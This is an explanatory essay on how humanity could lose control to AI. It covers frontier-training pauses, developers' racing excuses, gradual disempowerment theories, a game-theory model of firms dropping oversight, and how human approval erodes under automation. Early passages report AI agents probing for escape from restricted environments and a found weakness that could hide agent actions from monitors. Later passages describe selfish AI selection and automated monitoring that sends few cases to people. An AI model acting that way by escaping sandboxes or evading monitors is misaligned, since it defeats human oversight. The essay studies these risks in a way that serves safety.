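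OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents search for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Separately, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pauses therefore allowed some safety work, but an 11-day stop is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long one.

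President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump replied to Amodei's proposal that "whoever wins AI wins". This reply is evidence that he made a choice, because he could have supported coordination among the American companies. It is weaker evidence that he knowingly accepted a catastrophic risk, because he may not share Amodei's view of the danger. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump's government did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

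On 30 November, shortly after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, its chief executive proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed an early stage in training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

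Critics thought this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that waiting 60 to 90 days after each improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Waiting 14 days would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts from a group that favours a pause. But they show why delaying one stage of training need not delay the danger by the same amount, since other research continues in the meantime.

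In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car rather than slow down a little, as Amodei prefers. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. They disagree about whether companies can learn to build AI safely while continuing to make it stronger.

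### The excuse that others would continue

Developers often say that if they stopped, others would not. In Amodei's version of this argument, stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Whether this excuses a company depends partly on the difference it makes. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company leaves the race and 10% if it stays. Staying then makes everyone safer. But the company's presence may also make its rivals hurry. If that raises the chance to 15%, staying makes everyone less safe, even though the rivals would have continued without it.

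Amodei reports that when new recruits tell other companies which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies become more interested in that practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. By Amodei's account, a company can influence its rivals' safety practices to some extent without being the leader, which weakens the case for staying in front.

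The excuse that rivals would build the system anyway also has a moral limit. A getaway driver is still to blame for his part in a robbery, even if the gang had another driver ready and his refusal would not have prevented it. The comparison applies to a developer only if building the system is wrong in the first place, and Amodei denies that it is. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On that view, what rivals do is not enough of an excuse, and the decision to build depends on his judgement that safe development is possible.

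The excuse justifies even less when companies could act together. If five companies would each stop if the others did, each can truthfully say that it cannot end the race alone, but this does not justify refusing an agreement or opposing a law that would bind them all. Amodei's call for compulsory rules is therefore consistent with his excuse, while a company that made the same excuse but lobbied against such rules would be harder to believe.

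Governments have more power to stop their own companies, but each can still say that other governments will not stop. Lifland argues that the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This plan would test the claim that others will not stop. But China could use the pause to catch up, and Amodei warns that compliance with any agreement would be hard to verify.

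### Who may decide for everyone

A patient can consent to a dangerous operation on herself, but she can't consent for the other patients on the ward. Similarly, customers who accept an AI company's terms cannot accept a risk of disempowerment on behalf of people who have never used its products. Shareholders can authorise a company to risk their money, but they cannot authorise it to risk other people's lives.

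An elected government has a better claim to decide. It already allows people to impose some risks on others, such as those of aircraft and nuclear power stations, under laws that voters can later change. But its voters cannot consent for foreigners or future generations. Permanent disempowerment would also take away voters' ability to correct the mistake, and that ability is part of what gives an elected government its authority. A government that seized power with AI would have no such claim, and neither would a group that chose successors for humanity.

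Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since one objector could then block any new technology. A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and many more people could die if medical research were delayed for long. Those deaths would be permanent, but the people still alive could lift the ban. Governments therefore have a stronger claim to delay a dangerous technology than to risk everybody's future on it. Their authority to delay it is still limited, because enforcing a worldwide ban might itself require a dangerous concentration of power.

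An agreement among most of the world's governments would come closer to representing everyone, though many of those governments are not elected. National legislatures can act sooner. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The new Congress has a Democratic majority, which may improve the chances of a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

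## How it could happen although nobody decided it

People could also lose their roles without a power-seeking machine, a coup or a reckless developer. Firms, ministries and households would each hand over tasks one at a time because machines did them better or more cheaply. Together, these choices could lead to an outcome that nobody had intended or could reverse. Writers have warned of this since the age of steam.

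### From Butler to Kaczynski

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Half in jest, he argued that people were creating their own successors by making machines ever more powerful and better able to regulate themselves. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need people to build and repair them. Butler called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if people said this was impossible, that would prove their servitude had already begun.

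Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an imaginary treatise on the same danger, in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise's writer fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are changing, and he wants people to restrain them while they still can. He expects no open conflict. He thinks most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that the change will be too gradual to hurt their pride.

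A later version of the argument appears in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage about a future in which machines do everything better than people. In this passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, but they do not hand over power on purpose and the machines do not seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

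Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, wrote the passage. He sent or delivered 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, mainly to scientists, killing three people and injuring 23, according to DW's *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski dies in prison aged 81* (2023). Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought the reasoning in the passage needed an answer. Kaczynski's crimes do not show that the reasoning is wrong, though nothing in it justifies them.

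The reasoning has a gap, because people can depend on machines without losing control to them. A city would be helpless without electricity, but the power grid does not make the city's decisions. People who depend on machines lose control only if the machines also make the important decisions and people can no longer replace them with machines that would decide differently.

### Measures, competition and selection

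Later writers tried to explain what would push people into this position. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often not what they want. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, partly by making crimes harder to report. Reported crime would fall each year while the streets became more dangerous. Christiano doubts that a malicious system will take its creators by surprise.

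Christiano also expects training to produce some patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as happens in competitive economies and ecosystems. Such patterns could dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. This is closer to machines deciding for themselves, although nobody would have designed the patterns and they might not amount to a plan.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the change. If they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they would have nobody else to do it. Together, the employees would also be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

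Another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, wrote in 2021 about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue regardless of which agents take part. If a manager refuses to automate her department, for example, her board may replace her or a competitor may take her customers, and the work is automated anyway. Removing any one person or machine from such a process would change very little, so it would be a mistake to look for a single one behind it.

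*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example that Critch published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023. Companies automate their internal work to become faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Once the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, they no longer depend on people as workers or customers, and so have no business reason to protect them. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. This is his personal judgement, and many researchers would give a far lower figure.

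Dan Hendrycks, who also works on AI safety, compared the process to natural selection in 2023. AI systems differ from one another, and developers carry features of successful systems over into new ones, so features that help systems spread become more common, whether or not anybody wants them to. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, which could lead to human extinction. Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, gave the example of South America's marsupials, most of which died out within a few thousand years after slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north.

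But selection does not always favour selfishness. Dog breeders have produced obedient animals by choosing which ones to breed. Butler noticed in 1863 that usefulness to people shaped machines much as natural selection shaped animals. As long as customers and developers decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience too. They would need to tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient, and to prefer obedience even when a less controlled system earned more.

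### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and his coauthors give the fullest account of drift so far. They make six claims:

1. People influence large systems such as the economy, culture and the state, and these systems mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting for instance, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
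3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all fail people together, people will lose their influence over what happens, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

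The argument depends mostly on the influence people have without trying. A woman can buy coffee every morning because farmers, lorry drivers and café staff want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. None of them has to care about her. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Firms therefore have to hire people and sell to them.

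If AI did most people's work, firms would no longer need to pay them, and they would have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over, which would leave fewer skilled people and give firms even more reason to use AI. People might still live comfortably on investments or public payments while directing a shrinking part of the economy. In a worse case, automated firms would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was rich.

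Culture has also depended on people. A custom that ruined the community practising it usually disappeared with that community, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems also create and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to carry it. Kulveit and his coauthors give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but Sydney had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

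Governments have needed taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate their citizens and, in many countries, to let them vote. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on the profits of AI companies could have the same effect. Automated police and armies would have no people in them who might refuse an order, as in the coups that Davidson and his coauthors describe. But a government that isn't planning a coup might still automate them, just to save money or keep up with a rival state.

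### How the failures reinforce one another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but Kulveit and his coauthors argue that the connections that might let these systems correct each other can also carry harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes would help them replace more people.

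Trying to fix the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and sends everyone a monthly payment, people can live without wages, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what they may see, it gains power over what voters know. Neither measure is necessarily a mistake, but each makes people rely more on a state that has fewer reasons to serve them.

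No step in this account requires AI systems to scheme. Every system could do exactly what its user asked. A company could ask for higher profits, a ministry for faster decisions and a lonely man for a patient companion, and all of them could be satisfied. Kulveit and his coauthors therefore conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. It would prevent the takeover described earlier, but people could still use obedient machines to replace one another.

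### Two firms and the cost of oversight

A simple game shows how competition can produce a result that no competitor wants. Two firms sell the same service, and each employs people to check its AI system's decisions. The numbers are invented and stand for profits.

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps oversight | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
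| Firm A drops oversight | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If the director of firm A expects firm B to keep its checkers, her firm will earn 4 if she dismisses her own and 3 if she keeps them. If she expects B to dismiss its checkers, her firm will earn 2 if she does the same and 1 if she keeps hers. Dismissing them earns her firm 1 more in both cases, so she does it. B's director reasons the same way, and both firms earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept their checkers. Together, the two decisions leave the market without any oversight, which neither director chose. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

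A law could change the result by imposing a fine of 1.5 on any firm that drops oversight. Dropping it would then earn 2.5 instead of 4 if the other firm keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the other firm drops it too. Keeping oversight would be better in both cases, so both firms would keep it, earn 3 and never pay the fine. Both directors therefore have a reason to support the law, even though it restricts them.

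The firms might also keep oversight without a law if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each year has a three in four chance of being followed by another, so that they compete for four years on average. If both keep oversight throughout, each can expect to earn 12 in total. A firm that drops oversight at the start earns 4 in the first year. But if its rival then drops oversight for good, the first firm can expect only 2 a year for an average of three more years, or 10 in total. Cooperation works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. It also becomes harder with fifty firms, or when a newcomer with no checkers can enter the market.

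The game assumes that both firms lose when both drop oversight. If they earned 3.5 each instead, because machines did the job better without the checkers, the directors would be pleased and would oppose the law. Any loss of human control would fall on other people. That loss would still be drift if the directors never aimed at it, but they would not be trapped.

### Whether people would notice and resist

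In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind leave out society's reactions. He argues that Kulveit and his coauthors describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, and that they treat people as onlookers while technology develops by its own logic.

He has some historical support. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise than earlier machine-breakers were. He also cites psychological research suggesting that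 people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back.

Jedlička expects people who work for AI companies, own shares in them or have grown attached to an AI companion to defend the technology. The result could be strikes, new laws, violent conflict or even a revolution, and could differ between countries. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, so he doubts that both would follow the same path as the United States.

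Kulveit and his coauthors anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people may notice, but think those who resist will be at a disadvantage. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt. A country that restricts AI may fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least influence. People may also have little desire to resist while incomes are rising. Joy showed Kurzweil's vision of people merging with machines to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

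Past resistance is stronger evidence for Jedlička's claim that people would react than for the hope that they would win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that today's protests are too small to stop AI and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. The screenwriters had influence because studios needed scripts. If AI could write equally good ones, a strike would cost the studios much less. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people, but fewer people will have lost enough by then to join it.

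The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Kulveit and his coauthors think people can still intervene, and suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. Jedlička accepts that their scenario could unfold for years before unrest interrupted it. Neither paper estimates how likely people are to succeed, and Jedlička says his framework is not a complete predictive model. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is the only possible outcome, but it does not show that the danger is small.

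### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Machines have owners, who can sell them, switch them off or order them to serve people. In an automated economy, shareholders would still elect directors and citizens would still elect governments. On this view, people could stop working without giving up power, much as a landlord can live on rent and still control the property.

Kulveit and his coauthors cite a counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution, but they lost power to entrepreneurs because they did not control the new sources of growth. People who own today's assets might likewise end up owning only a small part of a much larger economy. The example shows that great initial wealth does not guarantee lasting power, though the comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost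 power to other people, and over generations.

Ownership also gives people little control if they cannot judge what their property is doing. Suppose a pension fund owns a thousand automated companies, and an AI system advises it how to vote at their annual meetings. The fund's trustees could reject the advice, but if they don't understand the companies' business, they will rarely have grounds to. Human approval loses its effect in a similar way inside a single organisation. Even if owners kept effective control, people who own almost nothing would have lost theirs, and power would lie with a small group, as it would after a coup.

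Voters have a stronger position because they don't need wealth to vote. A government that depends on AI for its revenue, police and legal advice may become less responsive to them, but it doesn't have to. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which shows that democratic habits can survive when a state gains a new source of income. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people for anything.

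### Whether the pressure is as strong as claimed

The pressure to automate depends on what oversight costs and what it prevents. If the checkers in the game caught errors that would otherwise cost a firm 1.5 in lost customers and compensation, removing them would reduce profits by as much as the fine would, so both firms would keep their checkers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect organisations to have such reasons for caution.

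Oversight could still become less worthwhile as AI improves, because in most trades paying a person to check 10,000 decisions would cost more than the one error they find. A surgeon's error can kill a patient, so hospitals might keep human checks much longer than online shops. But a firm compares the price of checking with its own losses from errors, and neither figure includes the gradual loss of people's influence over the economy.

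Competition is also weaker in some places than Kulveit and his coauthors suggest. Courts, public schools and monopolies do not lose customers when a rival becomes a little faster. Even Moravec pointed out that no market is completely free. Governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Kulveit and his coauthors would answer that governments also compete, particularly in defence, and that the more a rule reduces companies' profits, the harder they will try to evade it.

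Nobody has yet measured this pressure across a whole economy. Kulveit and his coauthors propose several signs to watch, such as the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A long fall in workers' share of income and a rise in spending that no person reviews would together support their account. If firms automated much of their work while people's pay and influence held up, that would count against it.

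### Whether drift is really nobody's decision

A prediction can change what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people's expectation of a technological breakthrough, perhaps before the breakthrough itself. If enough people believe the warnings, they may prevent what was predicted. In *Erewhon*, for example, the treatise on machines persuades the country, and after a civil war the winners destroy every recent invention.

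Jedlička also recalls the historian Alex Roland's remark that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. But in drift, people go through separately, and most are only following others. A clerk who uses AI to finish her reports on time has not decided that humanity should lose control, and she could not prevent it.

Humanity as a whole doesn't decide either. It has no way of weighing a choice and acting on it, so it isn't an agent even on the minimal account. Governments and large companies are agents, and some of them can propose, join or block an agreement. Once a binding rule is achievable, they are like a director in the game who hears about the proposed fine. If her lobbying defeats the fine, she has helped to choose a market without oversight.

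Public warnings also make it harder to plead ignorance. By the end of 2026, *Gradual Disempowerment* had been public for almost two years, and the head of Anthropic had called for legal limits. A minister who read these warnings, believed them and blocked a workable treaty would be deciding in the same sense as the bank directors who watched the monthly figures and did nothing. This doesn't settle how responsibility would be divided between her and her voters.

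A minister who doubted the warnings would be in a different position, because informed people still dispute them. If she examined the evidence and honestly concluded that people would keep control, she might be wrong, but she would not have knowingly let them lose it. If she never examined the evidence, she would at least have decided not to find out whether the warnings were right.

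## How human approval loses its effect step by step

Many of the choices that add up to drift leave a person formally in charge. A bank can truthfully say that an officer approves every loan even if she no longer affects who gets one. Whether her approval matters depends on her knowledge of the case, her time to review it, her competence to judge it and her power to reverse the result. All four can shrink while her job title stays the same.

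### Five stages of a loan decision

Suppose a courier asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. (The numbers here are invented.) At first, the bank's software only advises. The loan officer meets the courier, reads his accounts and forms an opinion before she looks at the software's score. She sees 12 applicants a day, so she has 40 minutes for each. After years of watching who repays, she can tell when a score is wrong, such as when the software has counted a one-off tax refund as regular income. The bank hasn't paid out any money yet, so she can still change any part of the decision.

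The bank then makes the advice the default. The form opens with "refuse" already filled in, and the officer must write a justification to change it. She has the same file and skills as before, but she now sees the software's answer before reaching her own. She handles 30 applicants a day, at 16 minutes each. She can still reverse any recommendation, but each justification takes her ten minutes.

In the third stage, she approves each case without meeting anyone. The software collects the documents, summarises them and proposes a decision, and she gets through 240 proposals a day, at two minutes each. She knows only what the summary contains, so if it leaves out the courier's new delivery contract, she has no way of noticing. She could still judge a full file, but she rarely opens one, and she seldom has a reason to use her power to withhold approval.

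After that, the officer sees only exceptions. The software decides 5,000 applications a day by itself and sends her the 50 it rates as most doubtful. She has almost ten minutes for each of these, but she never reviews the applications that the software got wrong and rated as clear. She finds out about a bad loan months later, when the borrower stops paying, and she never finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid, because he never got the loan. She also starts to forget what an ordinary application looks like. The same can happen in hiring, when a manager interviews five candidates and never hears of the 300 that the software rejected.

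In the last stage, nobody looks at individual cases. Managers see monthly totals, which may show that more borrowers are defaulting but not why. The experienced officers have left, and nobody who remains has ever decided a loan. If the courier complains, the bank runs his application through the same software again. The managers can switch the software off, but the bank can't lend without it.

A bank can skip stages or stop at any of them. Some applicants may gain from the change. If the software predicts repayment better than the officer did, more of the people who would repay will get loans. But if it is wrong about couriers, it will be wrong about all of them, and fewer people will be able to find out.

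### Measuring what the person contributes

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University found a way to put a number on this loss. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine's contribution does not explain:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision, and Y is everything the machine contributes, meaning what it measured, inferred and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a decision that is equally likely to go either way and 0 for one that is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once we know Y. The score runs from 0, when the machine's contribution fully determines the decision, to 1, when the decision is independent of it.

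Suppose the software recommends accepting half of all applicants and refusing the rest, and the officer is equally likely to override either recommendation. Half of her final decisions will then be acceptances, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If she follows the advice 80% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, and her score is 0.72.

| Share of cases in which she follows the advice | Her score |
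|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. They assumed an operator who makes the best possible use of the system's classification and her own observations. If the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from non-targets, her score fell below 0.2, and if it was more than three times as good, her score was close to 0. If both were equally good and fairly accurate, her score was between 0.4 and 0.6. Her score was higher if she and the system's designers disagreed strongly about how bad each kind of error was. It was then 0.4 to 0.5 even when the system was three times as good, because its recommendations no longer matched what she wanted.

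The score was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only stop one already under way. The model leaves out time and assumes that the operator thinks equally hard in both cases. A real operator may pay less attention when the attack will proceed unless she stops it.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of better or worse systems. The predicted scores correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little, so they contributed more than they should have. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a better outcome for the courier.

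The measure can also give misleading scores. If the officer ignored the software and tossed a coin, she would score 1, because random overrides count as control. If she studied every file and independently reached the software's answer 95% of the time, she would score 0.29, the same as a colleague who read nothing and overrode one case in 20 at random. If she always did the opposite of the software's advice, she would score 0. And if the software recommended refusal for everyone, any officer who sometimes accepted would score 1, however rarely.

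The score is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show what the officer contributed to the courier's refusal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures for single past events. None of these measures assigns blame. An officer might score 0.08 because she stopped reading the files or because the bank gave her ten seconds for each, and we would judge her differently in each case.

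### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, but it still dropped from about 82% to about 45%. Loan officers might do better or worse, since they look at different evidence and work under different pressures.

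*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several causes of this behaviour. One is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, as the officer does when the form is filled in for her. Another is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. People also look for shortcuts. Some experienced programmers who supervise AI agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

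An AI agent is harder to supervise than loan software because it may take hundreds of steps and produce records faster than anyone can read them. Its user must also judge whether each step is safe and keep track of the plan while pursuing her own goal.

Feeling responsible may not be enough to keep people alert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of drivers and self-driving cars. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Most accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control. Intentions are only a rough guide to what drivers would do in an emergency.

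People don't always trust machines too much, as the weak performers in Douer and Meyer's experiments showed. The officer needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and she can't learn this if she rarely finds out how its decisions turned out.

### Handover in practice

Programmers have already gone through some of these stages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before each action. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. This does not prove that they weren't reading the requests, since a careful programmer would also approve most requests from an agent that usually proposed sensible steps. Douer and Meyer's measure can't show whether they were reading either. The suggested answer is always yes, so the score would be 1 even for someone who approved 99 out of 100 requests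 without looking.

In a study of millions of interactions, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without case-by-case approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. They seem to have replaced routine approval with stepping in when they choose, which leaves them more control than the loan officer has when the software picks her cases. The rates don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

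*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. These are extreme cases, and the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. It doesn't show only growing trust either. Manual approval was the default setting, and some users may have been adjusting the product to suit them, according to a reprint of the study, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

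Anthropic then changed the default, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). From 14 August 2026, Claude Code was to act on its own for most subscribers, with a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones) approving most steps. Users who never change their settings therefore move to supervision by exception without choosing it.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software hand tasks over to it more often than people who chat with it do. In 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of these business uses as automation, compared with about half of the uses on its public chat service.

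Anthropic has also handed over much of its own work to AI. Its R&D Automation Index grades AI research tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The steep rise is more informative than the exact figure, although overly generous ratings could have exaggerated the rise too.

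The same report shows supervision by exception on a large scale. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand, so roughly one transcript in every one to two million reached a person this way. Staff also see some of the agents' work while doing their jobs. But if both monitors missed the same kind of problem, those 50 cases would not reveal it.

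Individuals hand over personal decisions as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and tell them when to send it, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. The most common severe problem, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

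These ratings measure what a conversation could lead to, and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. In a few cases they could, as when users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted and wrote that "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users also rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over decisions without anyone there intending it.

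Relying on a machine is not always a loss of control in their sense. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still goes where she wants.

### Why people may want the handover

Saving time is one reason to let a machine decide. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, suggested another in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He thought people wanted to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by shifting it elsewhere, for example onto a machine they could not fully understand but believed to be objective. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that each can believe he did not fire a fatal shot.

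A loan officer who refuses the courier a loan in person may feel guilty about it afterwards. If the software refuses him and she only confirms the result, she can tell herself that she had no real choice, and the software's developers can tell themselves that the decision was hers. Everyone involved then feels less guilty, although the courier is still refused.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation. Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were much the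 same.

| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the results themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

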